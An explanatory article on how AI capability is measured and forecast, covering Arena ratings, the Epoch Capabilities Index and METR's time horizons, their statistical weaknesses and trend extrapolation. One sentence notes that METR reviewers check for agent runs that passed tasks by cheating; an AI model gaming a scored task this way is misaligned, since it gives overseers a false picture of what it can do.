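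Ratings against problems come closer to measuring capability than ratings based on votes, because whether a solution is correct doesn't depend on voters' tastes. A 100-point gain in such a rating means that a model now has a 64% chance of solving a problem it used to have a 50% chance of solving. But the formula doesn't guarantee that going from 1500 to 1600 is as useful in practice as going from 2500 to 2600, and other ability scales have the same limitation.

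If Arena's top rating reaches 1600 in September 2027, users should prefer the model with that rating to Claude Fable 5 about 63% of the time on prompts like today's. The rating would be the same whether the new model led because it wrote better prose or because it found proofs that Claude Fable 5 could not.

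## The Epoch Capabilities Index: one scale from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models released years apart on one ability scale. It doesn't use votes and relies largely on existing benchmark scores. The index has 41 component benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Google DeepMind funded the research behind the index, and some of its safety researchers co-authored the paper (Ho et al.), but Epoch AI owns the index and runs it independently.

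### How the index outlives its tests

Three mathematics tests in Epoch AI's data from late 2025 show how such a scale can cover a wider range of ability than any one benchmark. GSM8K separates Llama 2-7B, a small Meta model from July 2023 that scored 17%, from GPT-4. The mock competition problems separate GPT-4 from GPT-5, which scored 87%, and FrontierMath is hard enough to measure stronger models. Models tested on two benchmarks of adjacent difficulty link them, so the fit can compare Llama 2-7B with GPT-5 even though the two shared none of the three tests. GSM8K is saturated, but its old results still determine the early part of the scale.

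The scale is weakest where neighbouring tests barely overlap. Only five model versions in these data have scores on both GSM8K and the mock competition. They scored between 82% and 92% on GSM8K and between 1% and 7% on the mock competition, near the ends of both curves, where scores are least informative. Other benchmarks also connect these models, so the index does not depend on this overlap alone.

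The index depends on a supply of harder tests. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included. A future model that scored 95% on everything would have no rating until someone wrote harder tests and ran the model on them.

### The formula and the first fit

The index applies the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks:

score = σ(α(C − D))

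C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its discrimination, which is highest when all the items are about equally hard. Epoch AI compares ARC-AGI with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the public scale. ARC-AGI has an α of 0.21, so its expected score rises from 20% to 80% as ability increases by about 13 points. WeirdML saturates more slowly because its α is 0.08, and the same rise takes about 35 points.

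Ho and colleagues first fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with three scores or fewer, but about four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs still had no score. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which it runs the same way for every model. The rest came from outside sources, which often used different scaffolds for different models.

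Ho and colleagues fitted every C, D and α by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. They added a small penalty on large values, called regularisation, to discourage extreme estimates where the scores barely constrain them, such as when every model fails a test. To fix the zero point and the unit, they gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

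For the public index, Epoch AI shifts and stretches these numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The two values are arbitrary, and the scale has no maximum. The formula only works for benchmark scores between 0% and 100%, so Epoch AI leaves out benchmarks that report Elo-type ratings, such as WebDev Arena.

### Where the fit misses

A single ability summarises the results fairly well, since models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The correlation was almost as high for benchmarks in different categories (0.68) as for those in the same category (0.79). In the original fit, the formula explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more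 than 40. The formula was fitted to these same scores, so the percentages are likely to overstate how well it would predict a new model's scores.

Predictions for individual models can be far off. In the late-2025 data, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored about 130 on the index, but GPT-4.1 nano got 29% on the mock competition and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 7%.

Ho and colleagues found that some of the differences between predicted and actual scores were related to the model's developer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on repairing real software, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower than predicted. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. They treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks involving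 images. Forecasts of programming milestones would therefore benefit from considering programming benchmarks alongside the index.

The difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are the least reliable, because almost every model scores near zero on them. With an α of 0.2, expected scores of 1% and 0.1% are about 12 points apart on the index, but they are hard to distinguish with a short test. Ho and colleagues think the fit probably overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. If so, a forecast of when the trend will reach a new benchmark's difficulty would be too late.

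### Benchmark weights and shifting scores

Because the index uses total scores, it is sensitive to how items are grouped into benchmarks. Suppose a model's coding score implies an ability of 160, its mathematics score implies 150, and the fit weights them equally. The estimate is 155. If Epoch AI then split the coding benchmark into two similar halves and entered both, the estimate would rise to about 157, although the model had answered nothing new. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark in two in effect doubles its weight. Fitting individual items would solve this, but they could get only total scores for many benchmarks.

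The Bayesian revision described below does not remove the problem, because it lets some benchmarks be noisier than others but still treats the two halves as separate evidence. Similarly, FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 and its harder Tier 4 already count as two benchmarks in the real data. There is good reason to separate them, since they are informative at different levels of ability, but doing so gives research mathematics extra influence.

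Developers can also skew the inputs by publishing only their flattering results. Epoch AI tries to offset this by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards that report every outcome. It has no similar remedy for models that developers have tuned to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far those models are behind.

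Published scores also change because each update refits all the data, as in concurrent calibration. OpenAI's o3 scores 144.3 in one Epoch AI table and 147.1 in another. Refitting may not explain the whole difference, because the first score is for o3's high-effort setting and the second table does not separate the settings.

Scores can also change because the scale holds two models fixed. Suppose new results raise GPT-5's estimated ability, widening its lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 5%, and leave the other models' estimates unchanged. GPT-5 must stay at 150, so each point now covers a larger difference in ability, and a model at 174 drops to about 172. A forecaster should therefore take all the scores in a trend line from a single release of the data.

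### The Bayesian revision

In November 2026, Epoch AI replaced least squares with a Bayesian fit. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) says the change gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. Ho and colleagues had drawn their error bars by moving one model's ability until the fit's total error rose by 5%. The 5% threshold was a convention, so readers could not interpret the bars as probabilities.

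The new method generates thousands of sets of abilities, difficulties and discriminations, and sets that explain the scores well come up more often. A model's published score is its average over these sets, with an interval that covers the middle 90% of them. The probability that one model has higher ability than another is the share of sets in which it is ahead. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put this at 72% for GPT-6 Astra against Claude Opus 5.5 and at 99% against Claude Fable 5.1. Readers could not work out this probability from two overlapping intervals, because the errors in two models' scores are partly shared. For example, if the method overestimates the difficulty of a benchmark that both models took, both scores are too high.

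The scores themselves hardly moved. Among models stronger than GPT-4, the average change was about one point.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no intervals because their values are fixed by definition. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two, and part of the uncertainty comes from not knowing exactly how far apart the two are. That part grows with distance from them, so it is larger for a leading model in the 170s than for a model at 145.

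The revision also gives more weight to scores near 0% and 100%, which had little influence under least squares, because Epoch AI now assumes that a benchmark's results are less noisy near those limits. If the noise is 10 percentage points for a model that should score 50%, it is about 4 points at 95% and 2 points at 99%.

The distribution that Epoch AI uses for the noise cannot produce a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch enters perfect scores as 99.9%. On ARC-AGI's curve, an expected score of 99% requires an ability 22 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.9% requires 33. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of cut-off affects the results. This matters most for the frontier trend, because the leading models get perfect scores most often.

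### More than one ability

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for structure in benchmark scores that a single ability doesn't explain. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variance. The first component captured about half of the variance. Its weights were all positive and of similar size, so a model scores high on it by doing well on nearly every benchmark.

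The second component was only borderline significant. It gave positive weight to tests in which an agent operates a computer or does office work, and negative weight to vision tests and FrontierMath Tier 4. It was called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models on it were all Claude models, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Many benchmark scores were missing, and the analysis filled them in from similar models, so the exact weights are unreliable.

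Other researchers have disagreed about the number of abilities. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 paper that found three abilities (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another from the same year that found a single general factor.

For a forecaster, why one ability fits so well matters more than the exact count. All these tasks may draw on something common, so that a developer who improves it improves everything. Or the tasks may need separate work, which developers do all at once because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the second explanation, since Anthropic's focus on agents and code did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. If that is right, a rising index is little evidence of progress on tasks for which nobody is training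 models.

Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the mathematics and software engineering indices keep the benchmark difficulties and discriminations from the general fit and re-estimate each model's ability from its scores in that domain alone. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160, and less well elsewhere. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so for the cybersecurity index Epoch AI added 34 benchmarks and refitted all the benchmarks together.

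Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 in every domain index, so these indices all rise at about the same overall pace as the general index. Readers therefore can't use them to tell whether mathematics is advancing faster than programming, though they can see whether one family of models has moved ahead in a domain.

A single scale works even less well when people are on it. Most people find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single order of difficulty fits both. The usual remedy is to give each test-taker several abilities and each benchmark a weight for each of them:

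score = σ(a₁C₁ + a₂C₂ + … − D)

In this formula, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, so many different combinations of abilities and weights explain the same scores. An attempt in August 2026 to fit four abilities, with groups of people included as test-takers, had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and test. Repeated runs produced different abilities until the researchers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. The fit then placed the leading models above every human group in scientific knowledge and below the experts at abstract puzzles. Separate estimates for the two abilities are more informative than a single number, but four of the ten final runs still placed the human groups differently, which moved the projected dates for overtaking them by months or years. The single index is the safer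 choice for following the frontier over several years because it needs much less data.

### What a point means

Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 set the current record of 174 in November 2026. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on the version of the index that Anthropic calculates itself, so scores from the two versions are not interchangeable.

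The five-point gap produces different score gaps on different benchmarks. On WeirdML, a model at 169 is expected to score 87% and a model at 174 to score 91%. On ARC-AGI, both are expected to score above 99%. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a simplified version of the index to estimate how much precision is lost as a benchmark saturates. A score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while 95% implies 176 ± 4, so a lead of a point or two at the top can easily be noise.

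Near the middle of a benchmark's range, one point on the index corresponds to about 5 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 2 on WeirdML. Epoch AI measures the frontier's pace since September 2024 at 14 points a year, or one point in a little under four weeks.

Differences between scores are meaningful on this scale but ratios are not, so a model at 174 is not 16% more capable than one at 150. Epoch AI says a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That equality comes from the logistic curve, and another S-shaped curve could space the same models differently.

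As with Elo ratings, equal steps on the index need not be equally useful in practice. When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of the tasks that models could complete, as the evaluation group METR measures it. By that relationship, the rise from 130 to 150 multiplied task length by about 16, and another 20 points would multiply it by about 16 again.

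## Measuring difficulty by the time a task takes people

The Epoch index needs conventions, such as fixing GPT-5 at 150, because it infers both ability and difficulty from the models' own results. METR instead measures difficulty independently of the models, by timing how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the time people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced this measure and estimated a horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the leading models of early 2025.

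A scale based on human completion time can still work when the test changes. Suppose a benchmark's makers replace one-hour tasks with two-hour tasks, and the best model of each year scores 50% on the current set. The scores are flat, but the horizon has doubled from one hour to two. Measuring this increase doesn't require shared items or a panel of old models, because every task has its own human completion time. Adding weak models to the comparison doesn't stretch the scale either.

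### From timed attempts to a time horizon

METR starts by timing people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a task typically gets about four human attempts.

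METR takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which limits the influence of one slow person. For example, times of 30, 60 and 240 minutes have a geometric mean of about 76 minutes and an ordinary average of 110. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid timing, often because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate.

Each AI agent then tries every task six times, and a program scores the results. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent passed by cheating. The time the agent takes does not count, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

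METR next fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the time the task takes people, in minutes. The formula is the logistic curve of item response theory, with the logarithm of t in place of an estimated difficulty. The log odds of success fall by β each time the task length doubles. METR gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks, so that no family dominates the fit.

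The 50% horizon is the task time at which the right-hand side equals zero, which is 2^(α/β) minutes. If α is 4.13 and β is 0.7, the horizon is about 60 minutes, and the same curve gives success rates of 80% on 15-minute tasks and 20% on four-hour tasks. METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and uses the slope of a straight line through the points to calculate the horizon's doubling time.

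A 50% success rate can hide large differences between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of all sets of repeated runs gave the same result every time, whereas METR's type of curve predicts about 60% if the runs are independent. Repeating a task therefore provides much less information than adding a new one.

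METR also publishes an 80% horizon, the task length at which the fitted curve gives a model an 80% chance of success. This is a weaker measurement, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers and cannot fit short and long tasks separately. METR (2026) notes that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model improves on long tasks that it usually fails. The extra successes flatten the curve, which can move its 80% point towards shorter tasks. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the published 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

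### Running out of long tasks

The original suite had 170 tasks, made up of tasks from two existing benchmarks of software and AI research work and 66 new short tasks. Most of the tasks used to estimate horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). On this suite, Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon of any AI model had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

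In January 2026, METR replaced its earlier task suite with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks. METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. The commentary *METR Time Horizons* puts growth in time horizons on the revised suite at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024.

Models soon reached the longest tasks in this suite too. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the suite had only 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. The human times for many of the long tasks were also guesses.

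The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, a difference of about 3.6 doublings. At one doubling every four months, the interval covers more than a year of progress. It extends much further above the estimate than below it because, when a model often succeeds on the longest tasks, there is little evidence of the task length at which its success rate would fall to half.

Small changes in statistical method also affect the estimates more when a benchmark is near saturation. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, and the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, according to a summary by 4o4-ai. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its current task suite.

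METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks with much longer estimated human times and more open-ended tasks. It also includes an index called MCI, which has its own statistical model. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

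A rough calculation gives the same pace. Going from 50 minutes to 40 hours takes about 5.6 doublings, and the update came 20 months after the original paper, which works out to one doubling every 3.6 months. The agreement is partly luck, since the 40 hours stands for "a working week", which is a round figure.

The calculation also compares results from different suites, which is valid only if their task times are comparable. Human time can link two suites without shared anchors, because a 40-hour task counts as harder than an eight-hour one whichever suite it comes from. But if the estimated times of the new tasks were 50% too high, horizons measured on those tasks would be 50% too long. At the latest pace, that error would add about two months of apparent progress at the switch from the old suite to the new one. Running the same models on both suites is a good way to check for this error,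 provided that the old suite still has tasks those models fail.

### Why a tenfold rise is not always the same step

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1, using results from 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, and used a flexible curve to relate that difficulty to human time.

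The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was only slightly harder for AI than a 2-minute one.

Suppose, for illustration, that difficulty rises by 0.1 logits per doubling of task time inside the flat stretch and by 0.7 logits outside it. Going from 3 to 30 minutes and going from 30 minutes to 5 hours are both tenfold increases, or about 3.3 doublings, but the first adds about 0.3 logits of difficulty and the second about 2.3. If ability grows by a steady two logits a year, models will need two months for the first increase and 14 months for the second. A chart of true horizons would show a burst of progress followed by a slowdown, even though the models improved steadily.

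The flat stretch mainly affects models of the GPT-4 era. METR's method puts GPT-4's horizon at about 4 minutes, where a small change in ability can change the true horizon a lot. For six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, the new estimates differed substantially from METR's, and some fell outside METR's 95% intervals. The flexible curves also predicted results on unseen task families better than a straight line did, on all 12 measures Nguyen and Fithian tried. Most of the improvement came from these mid-range models. For the strongest models, the straight and flexible curves are nearly the same.

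Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' fitted abilities without converting them to minutes. After they shifted and stretched the ability scale to match METR's, the two sets of numbers were almost identical (R² = 0.996). METR's straight-line assumption smooths over the flat stretch, so its published horizons track ability more closely than they track the length of task that a model can complete. The exponential trend therefore remains intact, and the chart is more reliable as a measure of ability than as a literal measure of task length, such as "4 minutes".

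Among longer tasks, too, there might be ranges where difficulty for AI barely rises with length. The tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 go up to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the nearly straight relationship between length and difficulty should continue beyond that. If 50-hour and 200-hour tasks were about equally hard for AI, a small improvement could quadruple the horizon. Difficulty could also rise steeply with length, so that a large improvement would barely extend the horizon. A straight-line fit would not reveal either pattern.

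### Errors in the human times

METR's fit treats each human time as exactly known, although many rest on a few attempts or on a guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through to the horizons and the doubling time. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the horizons |
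|---|---|
| Include uncertainty in the human times | Intervals 14% wider |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the spread between people | Longer or shorter by a factor of 2.3 |
| Take account of failed human attempts | 28–47% longer |

The doubling time is stable because it depends only on ratios. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, so is every horizon, and the growth from one model to the next is unchanged. Failed attempts matter because METR averages only the successful ones, which leaves out people who might have succeeded if they had continued.

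These errors matter to forecasters who need the date when models will reach a particular horizon. If the horizon doubles every four months, an error of a factor of 2.3 moves that date by nearly five months in either direction. Correcting for failed attempts brings the date forward by about two months at most.

An error that grows with task length would also change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's strongest people worked on its hardest tasks. If they did, they would have finished those tasks faster than the other people could, making the recorded times for hard tasks too short relative to the rest. If a true sixteenfold range of task lengths therefore appeared in the data as eightfold, models that took a year to cross it would seem to double their horizon every four months instead of every three. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

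METR thinks its task times are probably longer than an expert would need at work, because the people it hires know nothing about the project beforehand. It compares them to new employees or freelancers. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced team member does in two hours.

### Inferring human time from difficulty

Timing people is expensive, and most benchmarks have no human times at all. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, estimate the missing times from the AI models' results. They fit a two-parameter IRT model to several benchmarks at once, including METR's original 170 tasks. They then use the METR tasks, whose human times are known, to convert difficulty into time:

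log(human time) = slope × difficulty + intercept

The line explained 81% of the variance in the logarithm of human time on the METR tasks. On this line, a task one unit harder takes people about 2.26 times as long. Liu and colleagues used the line to estimate human times for tasks in other benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Verified, without timing anyone. They report that the estimates agreed well with the human times available for those tasks. To measure the trend, they took the best model in each two-month period and converted its ability into a task length. This length doubled about every six months.

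This result supports METR's finding of exponential growth but is not fully independent evidence. The hours in BRIDGE come from METR's timings, so errors in those timings carry over. The conversion also assumes a straight line, as METR's curve does.

The doubling time also depends on which variable researchers predict from the other, and neither choice is wrong. Liu and colleagues predicted time from difficulty. Predicting difficulty from time and then inverting the equation would give a steeper conversion, because the two variables are imperfectly correlated. With an R² of 0.81, each extra unit of difficulty would multiply the time by 2.7 instead of 2.26, and the doubling time would shorten from six months to about five.

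BRIDGE also loses some of the protection of a unit measured independently of models. If the answers to a new benchmark have leaked into training data, models solve its tasks easily, and BRIDGE's estimates of how long the tasks take people will be too short. The method also doesn't work for tasks beyond the best current models. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, Liu and colleagues left out the tasks that no model had solved because IRT cannot estimate their difficulty reliably. Longer suites will therefore still need human timings, or at least expert estimates, for the tasks that matter most to a forecast.

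### Which tasks the hours come from

A task suite can be unrepresentative even if its human times are accurate. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) points out that only 14 of METR's tasks took people between one and four hours, the range that contained the time horizons of 2025's leading models. If a model solves half of these tasks, the standard error of its success rate is about 13 percentage points. The tasks' topics were also public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, even unintentionally. The long-run trend is harder to distort because it depends on six years of models and on tasks of many lengths.

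METR chose self-contained tasks that a program can score. Kwa and colleagues found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and METR later found that performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic scoring. The November 2026 update includes tasks that depend more on judgment, and the week-long horizon does not extend to this kind of work. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

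In other fields, human time may be a poor guide to how hard a task is for AI. METR has found similar exponential trends in several domains, though at very different levels. A critic writing at Transformer objects that many of those horizons depend on guessed human times and unrealistic tasks, and that developers train their models heavily for all of the benchmarks involved. If so, the agreement between domains is weaker evidence than it appears. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work that found that human time only weakly predicts AI success on video understanding and on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Researchers can still calculate a horizon in such a field, but they would learn little from a longer one about which tasks the model can do.

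Company data also suggest a large gap between METR's tasks and ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success on METR's scale with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google. The METR-scale estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough, because Naam converted ECI scores to get the METR-scale estimates and the companies measured different tasks. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, horizons on real work would trail those on METR's scale by about 18 months at the latest doubling time. But Naam reports that the gap is growing, and if so, no fixed delay would correct for it.

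Human time may also stop being a useful measure of difficulty for very long tasks. METR requires a task to be one coherent piece of work, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that few projects lasting months are coherent, because people can usually divide them into parts and split the work among themselves. If AI agents could do the same, a model with a horizon of 80 hours might be able to carry out projects of almost any length. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing up a six-month project well may itself take months. A colleague of Cotra's has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. That might suit long projects better, but METR would have to link the new scale to the old one, and the two may not be proportional, since a project that takes one person ten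 times as long as another may take a team only twice as long.

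## Extrapolating the trend and checking past forecasts

Forecasters can extend a trend on any of these scales, whether the unit is an index point, an Elo point or a doubling of task length. The procedure has six steps:

1. Link the versions of each benchmark and estimate the error of each link.
2. Estimate every model's ability in one fit.
3. Select the frontier models, meaning those that set a new highest ability on release.
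4. Fit a line to their abilities against their release dates.
5. Calculate a prediction interval, the range in which the next frontier model should fall with a stated probability. It should allow for errors in the links and abilities as well as for the scatter of models around the line.
6. Test the method by hiding all results after some past date, forecasting from the rest, and comparing the forecast with what happened.

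Epoch AI applies most of these steps to the ECI. Its latest trend, which uses data as of 1 September 2026, is fitted to 13 reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026, and it rises by 14 points a year. A separate trend fitted to ten record-setting models without reasoning, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rises by only 6 points a year.

Such a line predicts how good a new record-holder will be if one comes out on a given date. The best ability available on that date will usually be lower, because the record stays the same until a new model beats it. On 1 September 2026 the line stood at 165.2, but the best model in the data was still Claude Fable 5, at 162.5, because GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had come out in July with slightly lower scores. Forecasts of the best ability available on a fixed date should therefore be a little below the line.

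The usual formula for a prediction interval around a fitted line is

forecast ± k × s × √(1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

Here s is the typical distance of the models from the line, n is the number of models, t is the forecast date, the tᵢ are the release dates and t̄ is their average. The multiplier k depends on n and on the probability the forecaster wants. The last term grows as the forecast moves away from the data. For the 13 reasoning models, s is about 1.2 points, or a month of progress, and the 90% interval for 9 November 2026 runs from 165.4 to 170.4.

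That interval is too narrow because the formula ignores uncertainty in the ability estimates. Epoch AI instead refits the line to 500 resampled versions of the index and adds the scatter around each line. Its interval for the same date, 164.4 to 173.9, is nearly twice as wide. Neither interval allows for a change in the pace of progress.

### Claude Fable 5.2 against the trend

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Claude Fable 5 had scored 162.5 five months earlier. At 14 points a year, five months add about 6 points, which gives a forecast of 168. The fitted line gives the same figure. Fable 5.2 scored 174, about five months of progress ahead of the forecast and at the top of Epoch AI's interval. If the interval is accurate, a new frontier model should score above it only one time in twenty.

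However, the two scores come from different fits, because the 162.5 dates from before Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian method and the 174 from after. The switch changed scores by only about a point on average. Even if it had added two points at the top of the scale, Fable 5.2 would still be 4 points above the line.

A clean comparison would require refitting the line to the frontier models' November scores. Fable 5.2's 5-point lead over the previous record-holder, GPT-6 Astra, does not depend on the change of method and equals about four months of progress at the trend rate. Bogaart and colleagues also place Fable 5.2 above the earlier trend, but caution that it is a single data point.

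### Forecasting a score when the test will change

Forecasting scores on a live benchmark requires forecasting its difficulty as well as AI ability. In the ECI formula, the log odds of success are α(C − D), where C is ability and D is difficulty, so over a year they change by α times the difference between the rise in ability and the rise in difficulty.

Suppose the best model scores 50% today on a benchmark with an α of 0.1. The forecaster expects ability to rise by 14 ± 2 points over the next year and the maintainers to raise the difficulty by 10 ± 6 points. The central forecast is a gain of 0.1 × (14 − 10) = 0.4 logits, which gives a score of 60%. The uncertainty about ability alone gives a range of 55% to 65%, while the uncertainty about difficulty alone gives a range of 45% to 73%, so better data on AI progress would do little to improve this forecast.

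The maintainers' past revisions are the best guide to future ones, if someone has measured how much each revision changed the difficulty. Revisions also depend on how fast models improve. If models improve faster than expected, maintainers will probably make the test harder sooner, which pulls the score back towards its old level. A question meant to forecast AI progress should name a fixed version of the benchmark.

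### Straight lines and S-curves

On a frozen benchmark, steady growth in ability produces an S-curve in the score, which rises fastest at 50% and then starts to flatten. When the flattening starts depends on how hard the test is, and it does not mean that AI progress is slowing.

Time horizons have no fixed maximum, so fitting an S-curve to them means estimating the ceiling from the data. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) did this in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, using METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The fitted curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. Ge and colleagues concluded that the data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They still called exponential growth plausible, and said they aimed to show how fragile such forecasts are.

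An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that date with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. If the curve passes near GPT-5, its ceiling cannot be much above four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released four days before the paper's date, had a horizon of about 12 hours, and even the bottom of its 95% interval was 5.3 hours. By November 2026, the leading models could reportedly complete tasks that take people about a working week.

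The fit went wrong mainly because it minimised squared errors in the horizon itself. A 20% error on a two-hour horizon is 24 minutes, while a 20% error on a four-minute horizon is 48 seconds. Once squared, the first error counts 900 times as much as the second. The last few models therefore determined the curve's shape, and the years of growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had little effect on it. In METR's logarithmic fit, a 20% error counts the same for every model.

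The S-curve had a much lower mean squared error than METR's exponential (27 against 340), but Ge and colleagues had fitted its parameters to minimise that error on the same data. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair and that a fair test would use later models.

Early data also contain little information about a ceiling. An S-curve that has reached a tenth of its ceiling is only 10% below the exponential curve it started as, and most measured horizons have larger errors than that. The S-curve therefore couldn't establish a plateau at four hours, and METR's straight line can't rule out a higher one.

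Ge and colleagues preferred a second model, in which a system's horizon is the product of its base capability and a boost from reasoning, each following its own S-curve. In their fit, the base curve inflected in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026. The model's forecast stayed close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattened. The plateau had not arrived by November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 set its record and the reported horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months.

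Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of several S-curves grows exponentially at first and then levels off after the last inflection. In the simplified version they analyse, the growth rate can only fall, because the logarithm of each S-curve bends downwards everywhere. METR's trend became steeper after 2024, and the fitted model can explain one such increase because its reasoning boost switches on when reasoning models arrive. Any later speed-up would need another breakthrough with its own curve. The theory is therefore hard to refute, since its defenders can attribute any continued growth to a new breakthrough.

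### Backtests and a forecast from 2025

Ho and colleagues tested their method by extending the ECI trend from the start of September 2024. The forecast was slightly too low for the following year. They had deliberately picked the hardest date, since OpenAI released its first reasoning models that month and every later record-holder in their data was a reasoning model. The error came from the trend, because a straight line assumes a constant pace of progress and the pace changed.

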